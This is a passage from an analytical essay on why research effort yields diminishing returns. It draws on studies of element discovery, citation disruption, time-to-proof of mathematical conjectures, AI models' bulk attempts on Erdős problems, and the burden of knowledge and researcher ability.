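In Arbesman's model, the number of discoveries per year is effort multiplied by ease. Nobody measured the effort, but if the number of new elements per decade stayed constant while ease halved every 93 years, effort must have doubled every 93 years. That is far too slow for chemistry and physics, since science as a whole was doubling every 10 to 15 years. Atomic weight, the model's measure of difficulty, therefore probably understates how much harder the search became. An element twice as heavy as another counts as only twice as difficult, even if making a few atoms of the heavier one takes a particle accelerator.

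Asteroids probably have a higher γ because small ones are far more common than large ones. When astronomers learned to detect objects half the size, they had many more to find. In the earlier model of a field with many problems, this corresponds to the number of problems rising with their difficulty, so returns diminish more slowly than they would under logarithmic growth.

The value of these discoveries has changed differently from their number. Oxygen and iron matter more to almost everyone than an element that decays within a second. If the value of new elements has fallen over time while their number per decade stayed constant, γ for value is negative.

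### Central papers in large fields

Another sign of progress is how often new work replaces old work at the centre of a field. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and compared years when a field published few papers with years when it published many.

In larger fields, the 50 most-cited papers stayed in much the same order from one year to the next. The correlation between consecutive years' rankings was 0.25 when a field published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it published 100,000. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers collected 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

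Part of the first result could be noise. In a small field, a paper may need only a handful of citations to reach the top 50, so a few more or fewer can change its rank. Slow turnover is also ambiguous, because researchers have little reason to replace a field's central ideas if they are correct.

Chu and Evans also used a disruption index, which depends on what later papers cite. Let f be the number that cite a given paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and r the number that cite only its references. The index is

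D = (f − b) / (f + b + r)

If six later papers cite only the new paper, three cite both it and the older work it built on, and one cites only the older work, D is 0.3. A positive value means that the new paper has tended to replace the older work.

Disruptive papers made up a smaller share of papers in larger fields. Multiplying that share by the number of papers published each year gives the number of disruptive papers per year, which is more relevant to returns than the share.

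| Papers per year | Share with D above zero | Number | Share in the top 5% for disruption | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

Larger fields still produced more disruptive papers in total. Across all field sizes, the exponent is about 0.7 for papers with D above zero and 0.4 for highly disruptive papers. The exponent for highly disruptive papers falls to 0.2 in fields with between 10,000 and 100,000 papers a year. This resembles Rescher's pattern, in which better work accumulates more slowly, but neither exponent is zero across the full range.

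These exponents relate one year's disruptive papers to the same year's total, so they equal γ only if the field has been growing steadily. They also compare fields of different ages. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans suggest that young fields may try many directions until they find a productive set of central ideas, which then lets them grow. In that case, settling on central ideas would cause fields to grow, rather than the reverse. Chu and Evans found that size still mattered after accounting for the passage of time, but they could not rule out every other explanation.

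### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that the average disruption score of papers fell by about 90% between 1945 and 2010, and that of patents by about 80% between 1980 and 2010. Many people took this as evidence that science was slowing down.

Total disruption can rise even if the average per paper falls. Sobkowicz cites an estimate that the number of papers has grown by about 5% a year since 1945, or 24-fold by 2010. If the average score fell by 90%, the sum of the scores still rose 2.4-fold, and γ for this crude total would be about 0.3. If the average had not fallen, γ would be one. The dispute about the decline is therefore about where γ lies between 0.3 and one.

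*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes much of the measured decline in disruptiveness to papers and patents with no recorded references. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later work can be counted as citing them, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of one. Removing these papers and patents eliminated the decline for papers and reduced it for patents.

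A small number of bad records can have a large effect on the average score. Suppose every properly recorded paper scores 0 and every paper with missing references scores 1. If better databases reduce the share with missing references from 10% to 1%, the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01, a 90% decline without any change in the science.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline does not depend on works without references. They and two colleagues have since published a review of other studies that also found a decline. This agreement is useful evidence, but studies that use similar indices and databases can share errors. Chu and Evans also used a disruption index, so if older records are less complete, missing references could have inflated their figures for small fields.

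Longer reference lists may also distort the score. A paper that cites 50 earlier works gives later authors more chances to cite at least one of them than a paper that cites 10. This tends to raise b and r and lower the score, even if the paper with the longer list is just as original.

It is also unclear how closely disruption tracks progress. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) interprets the index as a measure of whether a paper displaces the most prominent work it cites. An important extension of an existing theory can score badly because later researchers need to cite both papers. The missing-references criticism seems strong enough to rule out using the 90% figure to estimate γ, though a smaller decline in disruption may well be real.

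### Keeping up with other researchers

Large fields could have diminishing returns even if discoveries were not getting harder to make. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models N researchers, each of whom has a level of knowledge and acts about once per unit of time. A researcher can either innovate, which raises their own level by one, or learn from someone who knows more.

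In the best case, everyone knows who is ahead, researchers at the frontier innovate, and everyone else catches up by learning from them. With N researchers, the frontier then advances by about √(2N/π) levels per unit of time, or about 8 levels for 100 researchers and 80 for 10,000.

The square root arises in the same way as in the birthday problem, which asks how many people must be in a room before two share a birthday. Just after an advance, one researcher is at the frontier. When a researcher who is not at the frontier acts, they learn and reach it. The next advance comes when a researcher already at the frontier acts. With 10,000 researchers this takes about 125 actions on average, so 0.8% of actions are innovations and the rest are learning.

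In the worst case, researchers know nothing about anyone's level, including their own, and learn from people at random. The speed then has an upper limit, however large the community is. With the best division of time between innovating and learning, the limit is about 1.44 levels per unit of time, compared with one for someone who works alone and always innovates.

These results describe the duplication parameter λ, because they relate the speed of progress to the current number of researchers. With full information, λ is 0.5, and if the number of researchers grows exponentially, γ is also 0.5. In the low-information version, progress in a very large, growing community is nearly linear in time, which looks like logarithmic returns. But a community of constant size would also progress linearly, whereas under logarithmic returns it would slow down. The model contains no data, and its square-root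 result depends on stylised assumptions about how researchers learn.

### Papers and grants as measures of effort

Most of these studies measure effort by the number of papers, and even the growth rate of that number is uncertain. Sobkowicz cites one estimate of 4.1% a year over the whole modern era and another of 8–9% since 1980. If major discoveries became 2% more frequent each year, γ would be about 0.5 at the lower rate and about 0.24 at the higher one.

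Some of the recent growth in paper counts comes from databases covering more kinds of documents, such as conference papers and preprints. Researchers also have an incentive to split their work into several papers, and paper mills sell fake ones. These factors make effort seem to grow faster than it did, which biases γ downwards. But Lu and colleagues cite evidence that the number of experiments per publication has doubled. If each paper now takes more work, paper counts understate the growth of effort and γ is too high.

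Grant spending avoids some of these problems. Sobkowicz cites a 2013 study by Fortin and Currie, who found that scientific impact rises with funding, but at a decreasing rate. This is evidence that giving one researcher more money has diminishing returns, but the same need not be true of a whole field. If each researcher's impact grew with the square root of their grant, doubling one grant would raise that researcher's impact by 41%, while giving the same money to a second, equally able researcher would double the total. Returns to enlarging each grant could therefore diminish steeply even if γ for the field were one.

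Funders' own reports are little help in measuring what each dollar achieves. When Sobkowicz asked funding agencies how many projects had failed to deliver the breakthroughs promised in their proposals, they usually answered that none had, or that they did not provide such information. Researchers, universities and funders all benefit from reporting success, so nearly every completed grant appears successful. Reports collected over time would therefore show constant returns even in a field that had stopped making progress.

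## How long open mathematical problems take to solve

Mathematicians keep better records of their failures than funding agencies do. A conjecture is a precise statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Mathematicians nearly always agree on whether an argument settles a conjecture, and they usually remember when it was proposed and when it was settled. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures proved since 1960. The Adams conjecture took 8 years (1963 to 1971), the Weil conjectures 24 (1949 to 1973) and the Heawood conjecture 78 (1890 to 1968).

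A large collection of open mathematical problems could test the idea that each problem has a fixed difficulty, D, and is solved once the effort spent on it reaches D. But nobody logs the hours mathematicians spend on a conjecture, so until 2025 researchers had to measure effort in calendar years instead.

### Two lists of famous conjectures

In 2010, Arbesman and Courtland used 18 solved problems to estimate, in *New Scientist*, a 50% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. The problem is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. But a sample of solved problems leaves out the problems that take longest to solve.

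In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) included unsolved problems. They dated 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which mathematicians had solved 60 by January 2012. The number of new conjectures in this sample grew by about 2% a year, so most were too recent to have been open for a century. To allow for this, Hisano and Sornette generated artificial lists that grew at the same rate and gave each conjecture a random waiting time until it was solved. They then looked for the waiting times that best reproduced the real mix of solved and open problems.

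A constant hazard rate of 1% a year fitted the list of 144 conjectures well. At that rate, an open problem has a 1% chance of being solved in the next year, however old it is, and the average wait is 100 years. Three other distributions fitted about equally well, and the list is too short to distinguish between them. One of the three, a log-normal, has almost the same median wait (67 years instead of 69) and differs mainly for very old problems. After 300 years, about 10% of problems would still be open under the log-normal and 5% under the constant hazard rate.

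Hisano and Sornette also lowered the forecast for P versus NP to 41%. That seems to be the chance of a solution within 53 years of 1971, when the problem was posed. Since the problem was still open in early 2012, the same hazard rate gives only about a 12% chance of a solution by the end of 2024. Nobody had solved it by then, but a single problem provides almost no evidence about a hazard rate.

In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a 2020 page from the research organisation AI Impacts, Bergal analysed another list from Wikipedia with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. If 50 problems are still open 80 years after they were posed, and one is solved in the next year, the estimated share still open drops by 2%. An unsolved problem that is 80 years old today counts up to that age and then leaves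 the sample, so nobody has to guess when it will be solved. The resulting curve closely fits an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, which means a hazard rate of 0.6% a year and an average wait of about 170 years.

Both lists contain only conjectures that people remember. A conjecture that is proved after three years seldom becomes famous, and Hisano and Sornette thought their list was missing many problems with waits of up to a few decades, so they left out waits of less than 20 years. If the missing problems were included, the hazard rate would probably be higher in the first decades than later, instead of constant. Bergal adds that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the hazard rate for old problems look too high.

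### What a constant hazard rate implies about difficulty

Under a Pareto distribution of difficulties with exponent k, the share of a fixed list of problems that is still open falls as R^(−k), so γ is −k. If the effort that bears on each problem grows at a rate g, this share shrinks by a factor of e^(kg) each year, and

hazard rate = k × g

which is constant. The table gives the k implied by each study for two guesses about how fast effort grew.

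| Study | Hazard rate | Growth of effort | k | γ | Chance that the next doubling of effort solves an open problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hisano and Sornette | 1.0% | 2% a year | 0.5 | −0.5 | 29% |
| Hisano and Sornette | 1.0% | 5% a year | 0.2 | −0.2 | 13% |
| Bergal | 0.6% | 2% a year | 0.3 | −0.3 | 19% |
| Bergal | 0.6% | 5% a year | 0.12 | −0.1 | 8% |

The 2% is roughly the growth rate of the world's population, which Hisano and Sornette used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. They acknowledge that this rate is probably too low. With 5%, closer to the growth rate of science as a whole, returns diminish only slightly faster than they would under logarithmic growth.

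Measuring progress by the number of solved problems gives a very different γ. In Hisano and Sornette's data, the total number of solutions grew by about 3.5% a year, so γ is 0.7 if effort grew by 5% a year. The hazard rate can stay at 1% while solutions grow this fast because mathematicians keep posing new conjectures, which adds to the stock of open problems. Kwa's argument that mathematics has logarithmic returns requires this stock to stay constant, but it grew in this sample.

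If difficulties are instead log-uniform up to some maximum y, the hazard rate is g / ln(y/R). Since ln(y/R) shrinks by g every year, this equals 1/T, where T is the number of years until effort reaches y. The hazard rate rises slowly at first, from 0.2% with 500 years left to 0.25% with 400, then steeply, to 2% with 50 years left and 10% with 10.

This fits the two lists less well than a Pareto distribution does. A hazard rate of 0.6% to 1% would mean effort was only 100 to 170 years from the maximum, so the rate should have doubled within 50 to 85 years. Neither study found such a rise, though neither had enough very old problems to rule it out.

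All this assumes that the effort on each problem grows. In Hisano and Sornette's sample, the number of conjectures grew about as fast as the number of people, so the number of mathematicians per conjecture may not have grown. If it was constant, a constant hazard rate means that each unit of effort solves the same share of the remaining problems, so the number solved follows a saturating exponential as effort accumulates. The solution dates are therefore compatible with both nearly logarithmic returns and returns that diminish much faster. Deciding between them requires a record of effort.

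### Bulk attempts by AI systems

AI companies and researchers have recently produced such records, mostly for problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects these problems on a website, which listed 685 of 1,105 as open on 31 October 2025, according to Sawhney and Sellke in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). "Open" roughly meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched online for a published solution without finding one.

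*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 test in which Google DeepMind tried its research agent Aletheia on 700 of the conjectures listed as open. Aletheia produced 212 candidate solutions, and human experts graded 200 of them. They judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had intended. Eight of those answers were already in the literature. The other five, less than 1% of the 700, seemed to be new, though Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, counts only four.

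*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include old solutions that were found as well as new ones, and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they settled had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Problems on the conjecture lists may likewise have stayed open for a long time because few people tried to solve them.

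*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures. Bloom avoided obscure problems and chose ones that seemed especially hard and interesting, and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to write its solution in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

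Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, which brought the total to five. The table includes both rounds.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| #74, on colouring graphs | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126, on prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1, on sets whose subsets have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
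| #548, on trees inside graphs | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571, on graphs that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Total spending rose from about $20,000 to more than $220,000, and the number of solutions rose from two to five, which gives a γ of about 0.4. A logarithm with a little under one extra solution per doubling of spending fits just as well. The estimate of γ is also sensitive to how the first round is counted. A pricing mix-up allowed attempts in that round to cost well over $300, and GPT-6 Astra also solved #1 in that round, for $405. Counting this solution and correcting the first round's cost to about $37,000 gives a γ of about 0.3.

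GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table, or 7%, but it solved only five of these 61 conjectures, including one that it solved in all six attempts. If every conjecture had had the same 7% chance of being solved on each attempt, about 13 would have been solved at least once, and six successes out of six on a single conjecture would have been almost impossible. Most of the variation must therefore come from differences in how hard the conjectures were for this model, not from luck.

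Other bulk attempts had different success rates, largely because the problems were different. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose system settled 9 of 353 statements taken from Erdős problems. Some of these statements were variants or parts of a problem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an attempt on about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 sets of related results, so the success rate was around 9% if each set corresponds to one problem. Liu reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within days and revised fourteen.

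Most of these results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro. That average excludes the thousands of failures, which a returns curve would have to include.

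Individual announcements are worse in this respect. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers that made substantial use of AI, found 717 records of open problems, of which only 103 were still open. People write papers about their successes, so these counts don't measure how often AI fails. The review also could not find the year of proposal for 388 of the records, so dates are often missing outside the most famous conjectures.

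Human effort was rising at the same time. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes people who became active on Bloom's website in autumn 2025, including a customer-service worker who had almost finished a master's degree in mathematics a decade earlier. A faster rate of solutions on the site since then is therefore not due to AI alone.

### How the spread of difficulty shapes the curve

An AI model can attempt the same problem many times from scratch, which makes effort easy to measure. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attempts by small language models at 128 mathematics problems with known answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a problem is still unsolved after n attempts is

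(1 − p)^n

which falls exponentially. The data followed this formula on each problem. But the share of all the problems still unsolved fell much more slowly, roughly as n^(−b), which is a power law.

The reason is that p varied enormously between problems. After many attempts, nearly all the remaining problems have a tiny p, so further attempts achieve less and less. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears if the number of problems with very small p also follows a power law and, under mild conditions, only if it does. This is the Pareto model of difficulty with attempts in place of effort, so γ is −b.

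When p, the chance that one attempt solves a problem, is spread log-uniformly across problems, the share solved grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts over the middle of the range. For example, if there are five equal groups of problems, with p at 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in 100,000, ten attempts at each problem solve 15% of them, 100 attempts solve 35%, 1,000 solve 55% and 10,000 solve 75%. Each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points. Once there are enough attempts to solve the hardest group, the unsolved share falls exponentially.

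These experiments support the central idea of the difficulty models and suggest a way to forecast the aggregate curve with little compute. In tests on artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated b from how p varied between problems, with about a tenth of the error they got by extending the curve.

Mathematicians build on each other's partial results, whereas in repeated sampling the model makes each attempt independently. This learning would raise p over time, so returns on human effort could diminish more slowly.

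### When the method changes

AI has since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up" in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen without the force. Liu records that Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

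The costs of these successes vary enormously. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding solutions to ten long-standing problems at roughly $200 each. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is at least 10,000 times the average for the ten problems. The difficulty of problems does seem to span several orders of magnitude, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, and unsolved problems may extend the range much further.

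A curve fitted to human effort would not have predicted GPT-6 Astra's results on Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 conjectures. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, mathematicians would solve fewer than one of the conjectures a year. GPT-6 Astra solved five within weeks. Mathematicians would need nearly eight years to solve that many at the old rate, and longer if these conjectures were harder than the average famous one.

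On the old curve with k = 0.2, about 50% more total effort would be enough to solve five of the 68. But AI can be treated as extra effort on that curve only if the same problems are hard for AI as for people, and often they aren't. Conjecture #1 dates from 1931 and was probably the longest-standing open Erdős problem, yet one of GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost $405. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers says that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

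A new method changes the difficulty of every problem. Some problems that had been open for decades become easy, and people solve them in a burst. Returns then diminish again among the remaining problems, and the burst can be short, as the 172 failed attempts at 56 conjectures suggest. A better model can start another burst. In a single curve fitted to the whole record, γ would depend mostly on how many such changes the record happened to include.

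Token prices also leave out most of the effort behind a new method. The $220,000 spent on solving five conjectures excludes what OpenAI spent on developing GPT-6 Astra. Only some of that development spending should count toward mathematics, since people use the model for many other things, but leaving it all out makes the returns look far too high.

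## Why additional research effort yields less

Returns can diminish because of a field's problems or because of the people working on them. Researchers solve the easy problems first, so the later ones take more effort ("fishing out"). As knowledge accumulates, researchers have more to learn before they can contribute (the "burden of knowledge"). They may also repeat each other's work or avoid risky projects, and a field that recruits more researchers may have to accept less able ones.

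Any of these would lower the measured γ. A field can solve its easy problems only once, but training, recruitment and coordination can change, especially if AI systems do the research.

### What fishing out and the burden of knowledge predict

Under fishing out, the returns curve depends on how difficulty varies between problems, so γ could have almost any value. The burden of knowledge implies fairly mild diminishing returns if it only delays the start of people's careers. Suppose people have 50 years between leaving school and retiring, training takes six of them, and each doubling of cumulative effort adds a year of training. The first doubling reduces a researcher's productive years from 44 to 43, or about 2%. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling halves the marginal return, but here it takes 22 doublings to halve those productive years.

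More knowledge can also force people to specialise. If an invention that once needed one person now needs three, output per researcher falls by two-thirds even if careers stay the same length. The burden of knowledge could then lower γ much further.

Both explanations predict high returns in a new field, where the easy problems are still open and there is little to read. Their predictions differ if the new field builds on an old one. Someone entering gene editing still has to learn a lot of biology, so the burden of knowledge would keep returns down even while easy problems remain.

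Reducing the time it takes to learn would be a better test of the two explanations. Under the burden of knowledge, returns would stop diminishing if the time needed to learn a given amount fell as fast as knowledge grew. Under fishing out, people would have more time for research, but the problems would keep getting harder.

### Later starts and narrower expertise

The main evidence for the burden of knowledge comes from the economist Benjamin Jones (the growth models in earlier sections are by Charles Jones). In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009), he argues that inventors respond to growing knowledge by studying longer and specialising more, which makes them rely more on teams.

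Benjamin Jones's *Age and Great Invention* (2008) summarises the results of an early version of that work, which used American patents from 1975 to 2000. Inventors' age at first patent rose at a rate of six years per century. The number of inventors per patent grew by more than 10% a decade, and inventors became less likely to switch areas of technology between patents.

Longer training alone could have many causes, so Jones combines it with specialisation. If training time is the breadth of someone's expertise multiplied by the distance to the frontier of knowledge, then

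distance = training time / breadth

If training takes 10% longer and people end up with 10% less breadth, the distance has grown by 22%. However, the two trends could have separate causes, which would weaken this argument. A larger field can support more specialists even if nobody has more to learn, and people may train for longer because they are waiting for jobs.

Jones also studied Nobel Prize winners and the inventors of major technologies. The average age at which they made their great contributions rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Part of that rise came from the ageing of the population. After correcting for this in the American data, Jones estimated that innovators became active at about 23 in 1900 and 31 in 2000, and that they did not make up for the delay by being more productive later in life. *Age and scientific genius* (Jones, Reedy and Weinberg, 2014) also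 reports that the age at which scientists make great contributions has risen substantially, though some still make theirs very early or very late.

The world wars provide a natural experiment on training. Future Nobel Prize winners who were between their undergraduate and graduate degrees when a war broke out finished their doctorates about two years later than others. Those affected by the Second World War also made their great contributions two to three years later, but the First World War had little effect on when such contributions were made. The delays suggest that even exceptional people cannot skip training, but they do not show that the amount of training needed has grown.

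Evidence from physics supports the idea that the burden of knowledge can fall. The ages at which physicists finished their doctorates and made their great achievements dropped in the early twentieth century, reached a minimum in the late 1920s, when quantum mechanics became established, and then rose again. The other Nobel fields had no such dip. Jones suggests that young physicists could reach the frontier quickly because much of the older theory had failed. But fishing out could also explain some of the dip, because a revolution creates easy problems, and a student with an easy problem can finish a doctorate sooner.

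Jones calculates that later starts reduced innovators' lifetime potential by 30% over the century. At a growth rate of 4.3% a year, research effort doubles about six times in a century, so a 30% fall is only about 6% per doubling. If later starts were the only cause of diminishing returns, γ would be about 0.9. Even the 6% may overstate the effect on annual output per researcher, because a later start partly means more years as a student, and many measures of effort don't count students. But the 30% leaves out any loss from working in larger teams.

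### Soviet mathematicians and changes of field

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to the NBER's 2012 summary of Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. Borjas and Doran found that the American mathematicians whose research overlapped most with the immigrants' became less productive, even though the immigrants brought ideas that might have helped them. These Americans also became less likely to write a highly successful paper and more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing.

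The American mathematicians who were already there produced less, and the newcomers' work made up the difference. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much. Taken at face value, this means the marginal return to extra mathematicians was close to zero.

The more likely explanation is competition for a limited number of posts and journal pages. If a university hires a Soviet mathematician instead of an American one, the number of people paid to do mathematics stays the same. The effects in other countries fit this explanation, since they depended on how many émigrés arrived and how closely the country was connected to the world market for mathematical publications. Research effort may therefore have changed much less than the number of mathematicians, which makes the episode poor evidence about γ. It also doesn't rule out a benefit from Soviet ideas, since a limited number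 of pages could contain better mathematics.

The further scientists move from their previous research, the less impact their new work also tends to have. FQxI's *Risky Business*, an article on why scientists play safe, discusses this "pivot penalty", the subject of work published in 2025 by Dashun Wang and colleagues. The burden of knowledge would predict such a penalty, since people who change field leave much of their training behind.

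An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), suggested that the timing of rewards and changes in what journals want might also explain the penalty, and thought the study had neglected the benefits of changing field. If the main cause is the need to learn a new field, the penalty should shrink as newcomers catch up, and should be smaller in young fields with less to learn. Whatever its cause, the penalty gives people a reason to stay in a crowded field after its returns have fallen below those elsewhere.

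### When a new method reopens a field

Fishing out is hard to observe because nobody can count the ideas people haven't had yet. Old discoveries also look easier than they were, because students now learn the concepts that made them possible. Economists therefore tend to treat fishing out as whatever remains after accounting for other causes, so any cause they miss makes fishing out look more important.

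New instruments provide more direct evidence. Astronomers had known the same planets for thousands of years when Galileo found four moons of Jupiter with a telescope in 1610. They now had to understand lenses on top of everything they had needed to learn before, so a lighter burden of knowledge cannot explain the discoveries that followed. Astronomers had already found most of what they could see with the naked eye.

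The asteroid counts are similar, because better detectors revealed many objects that were previously too small to see. AI has done something similar for some of Erdős's problems, though it may also have reduced the burden of knowledge, since models are trained on much of the literature. But these examples exaggerate how often a new method reopens a field, because people rarely write about an instrument that found nothing.

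New methods can also make long-run returns look very different from returns in any one period. Suppose that each time cumulative effort quadruples, a new instrument arrives that doubles the number of discoveries from each doubling of effort. Successive doublings of effort then bring 10, 10, 20, 20, 40 and 40 discoveries. Returns are logarithmic while people use the same instrument, but γ is about 0.5 in the long run. Research on the instruments should count as effort too, even if another field did it. Including it would lower γ if that research grew faster than the field's own.

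### Less able recruits

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The main reason is the growth of higher education. Researchers are recruited from college graduates, whose share of the workforce rose from about 10% in 1960 to 37% in 2017. If the most able people were already going to college in 1960, the average graduate must have become less able since then.

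Ekerdt and Wu estimated this decline from earnings. The spread of earnings among graduates widened as more people went to college, as one would expect if the newcomers were less able. People who left research had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the edge of research careers are less able than average. They also cite a Danish study which found that the average IQ of doctoral students fell substantially after an expansion of doctoral places in 2002.

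The estimate of 49% depends on the assumption that the whole increase in the spread of graduates' earnings came from changes in who went to college. If technology or changes in pay-setting caused part of that increase, ability fell by less. As a check, Ekerdt and Wu compared their model with an earlier study of how much the decline in graduates' ability had reduced the extra pay that comes with a degree. The two estimates were close (32% and 30%).

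The appendix to the 2026 version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* adds evidence from test scores and patents. Scientists and engineers in a survey that began in 1997 had scored lower on an aptitude test than those in a survey that began in 1979, while other workers' scores had not shifted in the same way. Among patents from the same year and technology, those by inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 40% fewer citations than those by inventors who started in the 1980s. But Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that they cannot fully separate ability from experience, and that the burden of knowledge could explain part of the difference.

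Ability matters a lot if a few people do most of the valuable work. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, asked American professors how much salary they would give up for more research funding or less administrative work, and inferred from the answers how productive the professors expected to be. Within a major field, professors at the 90th percentile were about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th. Some of this gap may reflect advantages built up over a career rather than ability, and Bertolotti and colleagues treat their estimates as upper bounds. Even a much smaller gap would make the number of researchers a poor measure of effort.

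Ekerdt and Wu assume that TFP grows 1.5% a year and the number of researchers grows about 2.6%. Without a correction for researchers' ability, these figures imply a β of 1.72 and a γ of 0.58. The correction lowers β to 0.93 and raises γ to 1.08, so researchers of constant ability would have had roughly constant returns.

This is much higher than the γ of 0.32 implied by Bloom and colleagues' results, mainly because effort grew faster in their data. A 49% fall over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. Subtracting that from their 5.1% annual decline in research productivity lowers β from 3.1 to 2.4 and raises γ to 0.42. This is close to the 0.40 they found when they used a faster-growing wage to try to correct for the same problem.

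Ekerdt and Wu call the decline in researchers' average ability transitional, because it should stop when the share of people working in research stops rising. A γ estimated from the period of expansion would then understate how much progress later growth in effort would produce.

### Duplication and safe projects

Researchers working at the same time often race to the same result. In a survey Hagstrom reported in 1974, nearly two-thirds of scientists said that someone else had at least once published their result first. Some of this duplicated effort is still useful, since a second team can confirm the result or find a better way to reach it.

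Nobody has measured duplication well enough to say how much of the decline in research productivity it explains. If the duplication parameter is 0.75, a value Bloom and colleagues tried, duplication would account for 23% of the decline in the United States.

Duplication explains a decline only if the share of research that is duplicated rises as a field grows. If a fifth of all research repeated other work regardless of the field's size, progress would be a fifth slower throughout, and γ would be the same as with no duplication.

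Scientists who need a steady supply of papers to get jobs and grants have good reason to choose projects that are likely to succeed. If they have always done so, their caution likewise explains why progress is slower than it could be, but not why returns diminish. Caution would lower γ only if scientists became more cautious as their fields grew, perhaps because competition for posts increased. None of these studies estimates how much of the decline comes from caution.

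### How much each cause explains

Benjamin Jones calculated that a typical research worker contributed about 30% as much to productivity growth at the end of the twentieth century as at the start. Later career starts account for about 30% of this decline on a logarithmic scale, which is appropriate because the causes multiply. If later starts reduced output to 70% of its original level, other causes must have reduced it by another 57% to reach 30%. Jones describes the share due to later starts as nearly half, since the 30% fall they caused in lifetime potential is 43% of the total fall of 70%.

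The next table also compares each estimate with the decline of about 5% a year found by Bloom and colleagues.

| Cause | Estimated effect | Share of the decline in the same study | Share of a decline of about 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later start to careers (Benjamin Jones) | 30% lower potential over the twentieth century | 30% (43% by Jones's method) | 7% |
| Less able recruits (Ekerdt and Wu) | 49% lower ability, 1960–2017 | 46% | 23% |
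| Duplication, assuming λ = 0.75 (Bloom and colleagues) | 1.2 percentage points a year | 23% | 23% |

The shares in the last column add up to 53%. The true total could be lower, because the estimates cover different periods and may overlap. For example, if inventors become productive later because they are less able, the same loss could be counted in two rows. Some of the remainder may come from causes outside research, such as firms learning less from each other, so it can't all be attributed to fishing out.

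### What changes if AI systems do the research

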